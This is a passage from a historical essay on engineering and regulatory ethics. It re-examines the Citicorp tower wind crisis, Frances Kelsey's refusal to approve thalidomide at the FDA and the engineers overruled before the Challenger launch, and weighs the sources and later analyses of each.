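The secrecy continued long after the tower was safe. LeMessurier had learned that an innovative frame could respond to wind in ways its designers did not expect, and that a routine substitution could remove a margin of safety without anyone noticing. Other engineers could have used both lessons in 1978. In a 2019 article for Engineers Ireland, Dat Duthinh finds it curious that LeMessurier did not try to change New York's building code, which by his account overlooked a deadly wind.

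LeMessurier had an obvious opportunity to discuss the crisis in April 1995, when he presented a memoir of his forty years in wind engineering to a congress of civil engineers in Boston. He discussed the Citicorp tower at length but left out the crisis, although *The New Yorker* had finished checking Morgenstern's article two years earlier and would publish it in May 1995.

Another of Kremer's examples seems to me more damaging. LeMessurier told an audience at MIT that he knew of an important fifty-storey building that was "totally under-designed" and likely to collapse, but that he would not identify it. If he believed this, he owed its occupants the same duty he had owed Citicorp's. Vardaro suggests he may have made the remark to show that his own confession was a choice, but that would do nothing for the people in the other building.

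Vardaro also asks whether openness about Citicorp could have prevented the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse, which killed 114 people in Kansas City in 1981. He thinks it unlikely because the Hyatt engineers had already dismissed contractors' complaints. He may be right about those engineers. But ENR sees a similar failure in both projects, in which no structural engineer reviewed a change in the steelwork thoroughly enough. A published account would at least have warned other firms to look for this failure. The B1M reports that Citicorp and the authorities had agreed to keep the affair confidential. Even so, LeMessurier could probably have described the technical lesson without naming the tower.

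### Two students

For years nobody knew which student had telephoned LeMessurier. In the mid-1990s Diane Hartley saw a television documentary about the crisis and recognised the building from her undergraduate thesis at Princeton. For the thesis, she had visited LeMessurier's New York office, where the engineers gave her a full set of drawings and calculations. She calculated that quartering winds produced stresses 42% higher than head-on winds did, almost exactly what simple geometry predicts. She could not find the firm's figures for quartering winds, so she asked for them.

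Hartley's contact was a junior engineer, Joel Weinstein. According to the Online Ethics Center, he promised to send calculations that she never received. He assured her that the building was safe and its design "more efficient". She had also noticed that the calculations she did receive lacked a second engineer's initials, which would normally show that somebody had checked them. She assumed that the mistake was hers, quoted Weinstein in her thesis and handed it in late. Her adviser, David Billington, questioned the inconsistency in his comments, but the academic year had ended and neither took it further.

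The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Structural Integrity* makes clear that Hartley never spoke to LeMessurier. LeMessurier remembered a different caller. In a recording that 99% Invisible used, he describes a male student from New Jersey, probably in architecture, whose teacher had asked him to report on the building.

Lee DeCarolis fits that description. He was a first-year architecture student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology in 1978, and in 2011 he recognised himself in a book of curious technological stories. In *Citicorp Building*, he recalls telephoning LeMessurier, who broke off for a meeting and, to DeCarolis's astonishment, rang back half an hour later. DeCarolis passed on his professor's opinion that the columns were in the wrong place and asked about the damper. He says he did not tell LeMessurier that anything was wrong, and that he "knew nothing" about quartering winds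 or bolts.

Later writers have confused the two students. Marani has both asking about diagonal winds, which contradicts DeCarolis's own account. Vardaro is certain that somebody quickly told LeMessurier about Hartley's question, but Holland says nobody knows whether Weinstein passed it on. On present evidence, DeCarolis probably made the call that LeMessurier remembered, and Hartley did the calculation that people credit to the caller. There is therefore little support for the familiar moral that a great engineer listened when a student found his mistake. Hartley's experience fits a less comfortable moral, since she asked the firm the right question and the firm reassured her without showing her a calculation.

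### Which wind is worse?

Hartley's question may have had a reassuring answer. Park and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a building like the Citicorp tower to demonstrate a modern method called database-assisted design. The method starts with pressures that many sensors record simultaneously across a model in a wind tunnel. A computer then calculates how the building sways and what force each structural member carries at each instant. Engineers in the 1970s had to work with averages and estimated peaks because their computers could not handle so much data.

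The tower's own wind tunnel results were confidential, so the team used measurements that Tokyo Polytechnic University had made on a square model of similar proportions. The model's sensors took 1,000 readings a second for 30 seconds, which gave 30,000 instants to analyse for each wind direction. The team applied these pressures to a 49-storey computer model with chevrons, mid-face columns and a central core, then calculated what fraction of each member's strength the wind and the building's weight used together. For the diagonals they examined, the fraction was between 72% and 82% in a head-on wind, and about a quarter lower in a quartering wind, between 53% and 61%.

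This appears to contradict the geometry that alarmed LeMessurier, in which a quartering wind puts 41% more force into half of the diagonals. That geometry assumes a head-on wind only pushes a tower backwards. But air flowing round a square tower also forms swirls, called vortices, that shake it from side to side, so a head-on wind loads the tower along both axes too.

The team's figures for overturning moment, the tipping force multiplied by its leverage, allow a rough check. At the worst instant of a head-on wind, the sideways moment was 6.0 billion newton-metres and the backward moment about 2.7. In the diagonals where the two effects add, the total is 8.7. The quartering wind's moment peaked at 4.3, or about 3.05 along each axis. Those add up to 6.1, which is 30% less than the head-on total.

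Without the sideways shaking, the head-on wind would contribute only its peak backward moment of 5.35, and the quartering wind would be worse. So the result depends on the vortices, but the Tokyo model stood alone in open terrain. Midtown Manhattan is full of tall buildings that disturb the wind, and Park and colleagues admitted they could not tell how much this mattered.

Duthinh, a member of the team, partly answered this in 2020, after he had seen the 1975 wind tunnel results for the real design. LeMessurier had said in his MIT lecture that those tests included the buildings within 2,000 feet, and that head-on winds still produced the larger overturning moments. His suspected mistake, adding the full loads on two neighbouring faces, would have come at the next step. Duthinh points out that under the current American standard, engineers take only 75% of each load when they combine them.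 That general rule still gives a total of 150%, so an engineer who followed it would allow for a 50% increase in the worst diagonals, more than the 40% that worried LeMessurier. Detailed wind tunnel data may justify a lower figure, but LeMessurier's assumption does not look foolish.

NIST's *Blown Away*, a plain-language summary by Duthinh, concludes that strengthening the diagonals "would have been unnecessary", whether the builders had bolted or welded them. That conclusion holds only if the tower was already safe in head-on winds. It may not have been, because the other mistake in LeMessurier's office, subtracting too much of the building's weight, had left the joints with too few bolts even for those winds.

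That shortfall mattered because a small rise in wind tension greatly increases the load on the bolts. In Vardaro's example, a 10% rise in tension, from 2,000 kips to 2,200, increases the load on the bolts by 50%, from 400 kips to 600. Park and colleagues tested the strength of the diagonals, not of these joints. Their work casts serious doubt on the sixteen-year storm, but it is weaker evidence that the joints needed no repair. If the joints fell short only in head-on winds, though, an orderly repair might have been possible without the emergency.

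The journal invited responses to the paper until August 2019. DeCarolis accepts its finding, but most later accounts repeat the older story. ASCE's review of Greenburg's book still calls the original tower precarious, and neither the review nor Holland's article mentions the reanalysis. Friedman also describes the danger as real and does not address NIST's calculation.

The strongest evidence on LeMessurier's side is still Alan Davenport's advice in July 1978. Davenport had developed methods for dealing with random gusts, and Duthinh is surprised that he did not catch the supposed error. Either Davenport missed it, or he had reasons that do not appear in the 1975 report or the lecture. Park and colleagues called for a re-examination of the decision to strengthen the tower, and an engineer could now begin one using the file at Harvard.

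### If the danger was not real

Even if NIST's engineers are right that the tower would have stood, LeMessurier believed it could fall. He had good reason to, since he had taken his figures to Davenport and then to Robertson, and neither had persuaded him that they were wrong. He also expected to lose his career, so coming forward was brave whether or not the tower was in danger.

He also did not need to be certain that the sixteen-year figure was correct. If he had given it only one chance in ten, the yearly risk of collapse would still have been about 1 in 160, high enough to make a repair costing several million dollars reasonable.

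An exemplary engineer should also get the engineering right, though, and here LeMessurier's long silence counts against him again. He told the people who could repair the tower, but Duthinh notes that he then lectured on the case for years without releasing his internal report or the wind tunnel results. If he did make a mistake in 1978, the engineers who could have corrected him had to wait four decades to find it.

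Even if the tower was safe, that would not excuse the press statements. If LeMessurier deserves credit for acting on what he believed, then what he told the public should also be judged by what he believed, and he let thousands of people hear that they were safe when he believed they were in danger.

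## How did Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide off the American market?

Nobody disputes that thalidomide was dangerous, so Kelsey's story does not have the main weakness of LeMessurier's. But popular versions tend to overstate how much she foresaw, how much she acted alone and how completely she protected Americans.

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. The drug seemed so harmless that Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness (Warsh, 2018). William S. Merrell, a drug company in Cincinnati, obtained the American licence and named its version Kevadon. Its application reached the FDA in September 1960, about a month after Kelsey started work there. In her memoir, published by the FDA, she recalls that her supervisors gave her the file because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy.

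### The sixty-day rule

In 1937, a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. Kelsey, then a graduate student in Chicago, worked in the laboratory that identified the poison. Congress responded with the drug law of 1938, which required manufacturers to give the FDA adequate evidence that a new drug was safe for its labeled use.

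The manufacturer did not usually have to show that the drug worked. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described one exception in *Durovic v. Richardson* (1973), a case about a disputed cancer treatment. The FDA asked for evidence of effectiveness when a drug was meant for a life-threatening disease, since a useless drug could keep patients from a treatment that might save them. The exception did not cover sleeping pills such as thalidomide.

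The ruling also explains how the FDA handled an application:

1. If the application was complete, the FDA filed it, and a 60-day clock started. The agency could extend the period to at most 180 days.
2. If the FDA did nothing before the time ran out, the application took effect and the company could sell the drug.
3. To refuse the drug outright, the FDA had to notify the company and hold a hearing.
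4. If the application lacked required material, the FDA could call it incomplete and decline to file it. Once the company supplied what was missing, the application got a new filing date and a new 60 days.

The company therefore had to prove safety, but it could still sell the drug if nobody decided by the deadline. A reviewer who found the evidence weak had to say so in writing every time, with specific reasons. Kelsey remembered that the office sent reviewers a reminder on the 59th day. She had heard of one drug that reached the market because somebody missed the deadline.

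*Was Thalidomide Safe?*, an episode of a Scientific American podcast series about Kelsey, presents the finding of "incomplete" as a little-known loophole. According to the episode, Kelsey learned of it from her friend Barbara Moulton, a former FDA reviewer who had resigned in protest at the agency's closeness to drug companies. Moulton's advice may well have helped a newcomer, but the practice was ordinary. Ralph Smith, who became Kelsey's immediate supervisor, ran the branch that handled applications. His 1956 article, *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*, counted 10,350 applications since 1938 and classed about 1,800 of them, or one in six, as incomplete.

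The FDA also could not use the device to block a determined company forever. According to the Seventh Circuit, by the spring of 1961 a company that disputed the finding could insist that the agency file its application over protest, which would start the time limit for a decision. The FDA would then have to hold a hearing or let the drug through. Merrell seems never to have tried this.

### Four volumes of weak evidence

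The Kevadon application filled four volumes, each about as thick as a big-city telephone directory. Its three reviewers all found problems. Kelsey reviewed the human studies, the chemist Lee Geismar reviewed the composition and manufacture, and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama reviewed the animal tests.

Geismar had trained in Germany and could read the original reports, and she noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. According to WETA, she also found omissions that made it hard to determine the drug's composition and strength. Oyama thought the animal results looked good on the whole, but he questioned how much of the drug the animals had absorbed. Merrell reported that no dose, however large, had killed them. Thalidomide did not put them to sleep either, although it worked well as a sedative in people. Poor absorption could explain both results, and in that case the tests were weak evidence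 of how the drug would affect people.

Merrell claimed to have tested the drug on 1,589 American patients. Scientific American's *The Devil in the Details, Chapter One* describes one doctor's summary of 45 of them, some with insomnia and others hospitalized for psychiatric conditions. The doctor mentioned rashes, vomiting and convulsions in a few patients but did not give their doses or say how long they had taken the drug, and he had no placebo group. Kelsey recalled that the first submission contained about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. She showed part of the application to her husband Ellis, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, who called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon".

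On 10 November 1960 Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Warsh dates the application to 12 September, which would put her letter on the 59th day. The company had hoped to start selling Kevadon by Christmas, apparently the best season for sedatives, and already had enough raw material for 15 million pills. Canadian officials approved the same drug later that month, less than three months after Merrell applied to them.

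### Nerve damage and a year of pressure

Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, telephoned Kelsey a few days after she sent the letter, and again the next day after he had read it. In mid-December he and a colleague brought new data to Washington, but she found it unconvincing. In January he visited Geismar to discuss the chemistry, and he also complained to Kelsey's superiors and suggested they appoint another reviewer.

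Then Kelsey read a letter in the 31 December 1960 issue of the *British Medical Journal*, which a postal strike had delayed by several weeks. Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, described four patients who had taken thalidomide every night for more than a year. They had prickling, burning or numbness in their feet and later their hands, with leg cramps and poor muscle control. They improved markedly when they stopped taking it. These were signs of peripheral neuritis, a form of nerve damage that can be permanent.

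Murray telephoned several times that February without mentioning the letter. On the 23rd Kelsey asked him about it, and he admitted he had seen it. Scientific American reports that he had written urgently to Distillers, the British distributor, a week earlier to ask what it knew. Distillers had first heard from Florence in February 1959 and had put a warning on its labels by August 1960, before Merrell applied to the FDA. Kelsey thought Merrell should have known this. But she also recalled that the FDA looked into whether the company had been negligent and could not establish this.

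Murray went to Europe to investigate and came back with the view that the nerve damage was not very serious and that poor diet might have caused it. Kelsey's team asked for evidence and told him to question the American doctors who had given patients the drug for long periods. These inquiries turned up several more cases of nerve damage.

In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to Murray that the applicant had to prove safety, and that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage and had "not forthrightly disclosed" it. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes Smith's report of the phone call he then received from Murray. Murray called the letter "somewhat libelous" and asked whether Merrell was dealing with Kelsey personally and, if so, whether the FDA might reconsider what she had written. Smith told him that the agency backed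 her.

In September Merrell brought doctors who had tested Kevadon to a conference with the FDA, which Kelsey called "quite an ordeal". Later that month Murray telephoned again because he wanted to print brochures in October and not miss a second Christmas. By then the FDA had found the application incomplete four times. These accounts describe about a dozen calls, visits and complaints between November 1960 and September 1961, but the real total must be higher because they also mention repeated calls without giving dates.

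Kelsey seems to have regarded pressure from companies as part of the job, but she worried about what it might do to other reviewers. After the affair she wrote a memo warning her superiors that some companies were putting too much pressure on reviewers, and that a reviewer in that position might give in rather than quit. She later remarked that an experienced bureaucrat would not have written such a memo.

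### What she foresaw

The nerve damage prompted Kelsey to ask whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. If the drug could injure an adult within a few months, it might also injure a fetus, which could be exposed to it for up to nine. During the Second World War she had studied how rabbits break down quinine, an antimalarial drug, and had found that fetal rabbits could not break it down at all. Several of her FDA colleagues shared this interest and knew that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was particularly toxic to very small babies, and that some hormones doctors gave to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised baby girls.

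Merrell knew of no problems, but it had studied the drug only in late pregnancy, too late to reveal the danger to the limbs. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, the critical period for the typical injuries begins roughly three weeks after fertilisation and lasts about two weeks. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but refused to do a longer study. When the question came up at the September conference, even the doctors Merrell had chosen could see that the data were missing. Kelsey recalled that this ended their criticism of the FDA.

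Some later accounts credit her with more foresight than she claimed. Library and Archives Canada's *Frances Kelsey* describes her as developing a theory by May 1961 that a drug which paralysed nerves would probably do greater damage to an embryo. In her memoir, Kelsey wrote that she thought thalidomide "might well have an adverse effect on the child", but that she was not thinking of missing arms or legs. When Murray telephoned on 30 November 1961 to say that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug in Germany because of a possible link with birth defects, she was "very surprised". She explained that her objections had been largely theoretical.

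It is hard to know what the FDA would have done without the German news, but it might eventually have approved Kevadon with a cautious label, which many patients would not have read. The agency had previously accepted labels saying that a drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown, and Merrell was willing to print warnings about both pregnancy and nerve damage. Kelsey recalled only that the company "never quite satisfied our demands" before the news arrived.

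But her refusals had held the drug back for more than fourteen months. During that time Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had gone from family to family looking for the cause of an epidemic of phocomelia, a rare condition in which a baby's hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. In November 1961 he identified thalidomide as the probable cause and urged Grünenthal to withdraw it. Kelsey had kept asking for evidence that Merrell did not have, which did not require her to predict his discovery. She would have been right to ask even if the drug had turned out to be safe.

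### The people who worked with her

The *Washington Post* made Kelsey famous on 15 July 1962, when its front page called her the "heroine" of the FDA. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that the staff of Estes Kefauver, a senator who had spent years trying to pass a drug bill, leaked her story to the newspaper because they needed a character who would make the public pay attention. Kefauver's group also nominated her for a presidential medal, although the White House had already announced that year's winners. Kelsey received it in August and felt she was accepting it on behalf of many federal workers, writing that "this was really a team effort."

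Much of the evidence supports her. Any one of the three reviewers could hold up the application by objecting, and Geismar's questions about the chemistry were still open in January 1961. Chemists like Geismar also taught the medical officers how to write to companies and which sections of the law to cite. But only the medical officer signed the letters, which probably helps explain why Merrell directed its anger at Kelsey and why the public later gave her nearly all the credit. She did admit that the three were "not much of a team" in the everyday sense, because they belonged to separate units and Oyama worked in another building.

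Her superiors' support mattered at least as much. Smith left the file with her when Murray complained, though Merrell would probably have welcomed a different reviewer. She often took her problems to Smith's deputy, Irwin Siegel. FDA reviewers could not count on such support, since Moulton's superiors had dismissed her complaints about the industry's influence and reprimanded her.

Kelsey still deserves a large share of the credit. She confronted Murray about the nerve damage, pressed the question about pregnancy and signed each refusal. She took most of the personal pressure, in her first year in the job.

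### The tablets Merrell had already given away

Merrell could not sell Kevadon while the FDA withheld approval, but American law let companies give out experimental drugs without asking the agency. HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative* quotes the book *Suffer the Children* as saying that Merrell distributed 2,528,412 tablets to 1,267 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients.

Much of what Merrell called clinical testing was marketing. The company told many of the doctors that the drug would soon be on sale and that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records. One of the testers was Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician and a friend of Merrell's director of clinical research, Raymond Pogge. In June 1961 a medical journal published a paper under Nulsen's name that found thalidomide safe and effective in late pregnancy. Nulsen later admitted under oath that Pogge had written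 it. Nulsen had kept no copies of his data because he had reported his results to Pogge by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf.

The FDA did not know how widely the tablets had spread. Kelsey had asked Merrell for a list of its investigators and received thirty or forty names. In December 1961, after the German withdrawal, Merrell wrote to 37 American doctors, and the FDA assumed they were the only ones who had the drug. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962, and a passage in its withdrawal letter made officials suspect that other doctors had the drug too.

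On 6 April Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent six weeks investigating the epidemic in Germany. Taussig showed them photographs and case histories that left little doubt about the cause. Five days later the FDA demanded Merrell's full list, and it received the list on 25 April. The agency then had to track down more than a thousand doctors, and the government did not warn the public until after the *Post* article in July.

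The FDA had therefore been slow to check Merrell's assurances. Kelsey was not to blame for most of this, since she reviewed applications and had no authority to run a recall. She did ask large hospitals whether they had seen more babies with phocomelia. A Cincinnati hospital reported five cases but insisted that thalidomide had not caused them, and she wrote an angry memo about it.

Some children may have lost limbs because of those months. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* describes Jean Grover, who was born in Cincinnati in August 1962 with severely shortened arms and legs. A baby born at full term that month would have passed through the critical fortnight at some point between the end of November 1961 and mid-January. If thalidomide injured Grover, which she cannot prove, her mother probably took it around the time of Murray's call to the FDA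 or in the weeks after.

The official count of Americans harmed rose as the FDA investigated. An early press release in August 1962 said that more than 15,000 people had received the drug and that officials had found no abnormal births. Ten days later the FDA put the number of patients at nearly 20,000, including 624 pregnant women, and had learned of three abnormal births. It finally recognised 17 injured babies. Ten of these cases involved tablets from Merrell's trials, according to UChicago Medicine, and the others tablets from overseas.

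The true number is almost certainly higher. More than a third of the doctors the FDA questioned had not contacted the patients they had given the drug to, and some no longer knew who those patients were. The count could not include early miscarriages, and Kelsey never claimed it was complete. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book about thalidomide in America, has found about 100 living survivors.

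Her figure is less certain than the official one because phocomelia can occur naturally, in fewer than one birth in 100,000. The United States had about four million births a year, so up to forty cases annually could have been unrelated to thalidomide. But chance cannot plausibly explain a cluster like the one in Cincinnati, where Grover and about four others were born with similar injuries at the same hospital in the same year. The number of Americans injured by thalidomide may have been several times 17.

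Even 100 survivors would be few by international standards. UChicago Medicine estimates that about 8,000 infants worldwide were born with missing or malformed limbs, and another 5,000 to 7,000 may have died before birth. West Germans were taking a million doses a day in 1960. The United States had three times as many people, so if Merrell had sold the drug there on anything like that scale, it would probably have harmed thousands of American children.

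### What Congress changed in 1962

Kelsey recalled that five or six years of fighting over new drug laws "suddenly melted away" after the publicity. President Kennedy signed the *Drug Amendments of 1962* on 10 October. Companies could now sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it, and the agency's failure to respond no longer counted as approval. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing.

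Companies also had to show that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. This requirement is the best-known part of the law, but it would not have kept thalidomide out, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

The provisions on testing dealt more directly with what Merrell had done. They allowed the government to require three things of a company that wanted to test a drug on people:

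- It had to send the FDA the results of animal and other preliminary tests before the first human trial.
- It had to obtain a signed promise from each doctor to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on.
- It had to keep records and report the results.

Doctors also had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent. Senator Jacob Javits added this rule at the last minute, after learning that many people who took thalidomide had not known it was experimental. But Congress left a wide exception, allowing doctors to skip consent where it was "not feasible" or, in their professional judgment, against the patient's interests.

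The FDA set up a new branch to oversee such trials and put Kelsey in charge. She had about a dozen physicians to examine an initial two or three hundred drugs.

### The cost of refusing by default

Requiring proof that drugs are safe and effective before they are sold also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A reporter can photograph a child injured by a drug, but can seldom identify a patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. By the time Glauberman (1997) wrote a history of thalidomide and the FDA, frustration with the slow and expensive approval process had already led to faster routes for some drugs and to calls for further reform. Science History Institute's *The Woman Who Turned Back a Plague of Old Testament Proportions* calls Kelsey's legacy complicated.

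Strict rules also harmed some of the people they were meant to protect. WETA notes that the FDA later excluded women of childbearing age from most clinical studies. This kept their pregnancies safe from experimental drugs, but it left doctors with poorer evidence about how to treat women, and the effects have lasted for decades.

The objection had some force even against Kelsey's refusal, given what people knew in 1961. Barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills, could be addictive, and people died from overdoses. In April of that year Merrell argued that thalidomide was much safer in this respect, and Kelsey later conceded "a grain of truth" in the argument. If thalidomide had had no other dangers, the fourteen-month delay might have led to deaths, and people might have remembered her as a fussy official.

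Smith had already given most of the reply in 1956, when he argued that the necessary margin of safety depends on what a drug is for. The FDA would allow a dangerous drug if it could save or prolong life and no safer remedy worked. It required a much wider margin if a drug was not life-saving, or if patients had other, relatively safe treatments. A new sleeping pill had to meet this stricter standard. Barbiturates also had dangers, but doctors knew what they were.

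Merrell could also have shortened the delay. Kelsey told the company what was missing, and it had more than a year to collect proper case histories or begin a study of early pregnancy. It spent much of that time trying to persuade her that she did not need this evidence.

Another common reply, that a delay is temporary but a birth defect is permanent, works for a sleeping pill but not for a drug against a fatal disease, because a patient who dies waiting is also permanently harmed. Kelsey's refusal is therefore easy to defend, but it does not justify equal caution about every drug. Judging the rule as a whole would require counting the useful drugs it delayed as well as the harmful ones it stopped, and thalidomide is a single, extreme case of a harmful drug it stopped.

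Thalidomide later proved useful against leprosy and multiple myeloma, a cancer that had been very hard to treat. The FDA approved it for the cancer, with restrictions, because patients with a deadly disease could reasonably accept a risk that would be unacceptable in a sleeping pill.

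## What of engineers who resisted and were overruled?

Kelsey's superiors backed her, and Merrell never got its approval. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers advised the US space agency, NASA, to wait for warmer weather before launching the space shuttle Challenger, but their own managers overruled them. The next day the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

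Teachers usually tell the Challenger story through two men. Roger Boisjoly was a seal specialist at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Allan McDonald directed the company's booster project and was its senior representative at the launch site in Florida. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned both men within weeks, so their evidence dates from much closer to the events than most of what people have said about the Citicorp tower.

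### The seals and the memo

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed the joints between them with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up. At ignition, the pressure inside the booster bends the metal and opens a small gap, which the rings have to fill almost instantly. Boisjoly writes in *Telecon Meeting* that if the primary ring failed in the first 170 thousandths of a second, the back-up would very probably seal, but after 330 thousandths it very probably would not. A primary ring that responded slowly could therefore leave the joint with no seal.

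In January 1985 a shuttle flew after exceptionally cold weather, with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters and found that hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and turned the grease black. He suspected the cold. Soon afterwards his colleague Arnie Thompson squeezed a ring between two metal plates and pulled them apart at roughly the speed at which a joint opens. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) report that the ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost contact for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

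Boisjoly wrote his famous memo to Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, on 31 July 1985, after a different flight on which a primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and gas had eroded the back-up ring. He warned that if this happened in a joint between segments, success or failure would be "a jump ball", and failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a full-time team with the authority to fix the problem. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reprints the memo.

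Boisjoly's July memo warned about the joint at any temperature and does not mention cold. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* quotes the *New York Times* obituary, which instead describes the memo as a warning about cold weather.

Lund announced a team three weeks later, but in October Boisjoly complained that management was not supporting it. Another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report to McDonald with the word "HELP!" Meanwhile, Thiokol had told NASA it was safe to keep flying.

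McDonald acted less heroically in these months than he did later. In December he signed a letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although he noted that a full solution was some time away. The engineer who had drafted the request told the Rogers Commission that he did it because NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, had asked him to. Marshall staff then wrongly recorded the problem as closed, so it did not come up as an open constraint when officials reviewed Challenger's readiness to fly.

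### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters predicted about 26°F at launch time. Ebeling called the Utah engineers together and telephoned McDonald, who asked for a teleconference with NASA. McDonald told Ebeling that the decision should be an engineering one and that Lund must be involved.

The main call began at about 8.45 p.m. Florida time, after the engineers had spent less than an hour preparing their charts. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the O-rings and slow them down. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Thiokol expected Challenger's to be at about 29°F.

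Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked Thiokol's Joe Kilminster for his decision, and Kilminster declined to recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy challenged the engineers' reading of the data and objected that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights without one. By his own account, he may have remarked that a 53-degree minimum could delay the launch until April.

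Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four senior managers then decided among themselves in favour of launching.

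McDonald kept arguing in Florida while the line was muted. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the booster only down to 40°F, so he could not see how NASA could accept a launch below that temperature. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a large mass of propellant would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the seals froze. After the call he gave NASA three reasons to cancel: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and high seas that were driving back the ships sent to recover the boosters. NASA's managers told him it was not his concern.

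McDonald is best known for refusing to sign the launch recommendation. Chapman University's *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (2016) quotes him calling the refusal the smartest thing he ever did, apart from marrying his wife. Kilminster signed the recommendation instead and faxed it from Utah. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that one would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. But Mulloy was answering testimony already before the commission, so the account of McDonald's refusal at least dates from the investigation. There is stronger evidence that McDonald argued with NASA's managers that night.

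### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

NASA normally expected contractors to show that their equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that night that it was not. McDonald said much the same, according to a Press Herald obituary.

Lund's testimony is more telling because he was the one who changed his mind. He told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready, and that he realised only days later that they had instead been trying to prove the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Only custom had required Thiokol to prove its readiness, whereas in Kelsey's case a statute put the burden of proof on the applicant.

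Nobody could have met the new demand. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held even on the fatal flight. If the engineers had "proved" that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong about five of them. They had good grounds for saying the risk was higher than on any earlier flight, and that would have been enough under the usual rule.

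The participants did not all agree that the burden of proof had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, who thought the discussion was very much like an ordinary readiness review. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. The commission wrote of having to prove a launch unsafe only when discussing a separate dispute over ice, between NASA and the company that built the orbiter. On the O-rings, it concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Lund's testimony suggests how that happened without anyone openly ordering him to change his answer.

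### Did the engineers argue badly?

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on the display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. As Robison and colleagues summarise his argument, none of the thirteen charts plotted damage against temperature, and the engineers left out the flights with no damage, which a reader would need for comparison. They relied on the gas leak at 53°F, so NASA could answer with a flight in October 1985 that had leaked at 75°F. Tufte thought a single scatterplot of every flight would have stopped the launch. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* agrees, saying the chart would have saved the astronauts.

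Such a plot could have revealed that O-ring trouble was more common on colder flights. By the commission's figures, all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had some damage or leakage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with trouble was about 1 in 300. That overstates the evidence a little, because the dividing line was chosen after the accident, but the pattern is still strong. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis.

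Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they knew the O-ring temperatures for only two of the flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much other information, and had received nothing. Air temperature alone would not have been enough either, since on one flight the rings were at 53°F when the air was at 64°F. Robison and colleagues accuse Tufte of mixing the two kinds of temperature on one axis.

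It also argues that Tufte measured the wrong thing. He scored total damage to the rings, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal in the first place. On that measure, the October flight was a weak counterexample. Its grease was light grey over an arc of 30 to 40 degrees, whereas the January flight had jet-black grease over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. The engineers actually believed that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until the joint was fixed, but they had lost that argument in August. The 53°F limit was their fallback, which helps explain why it looked arbitrary.

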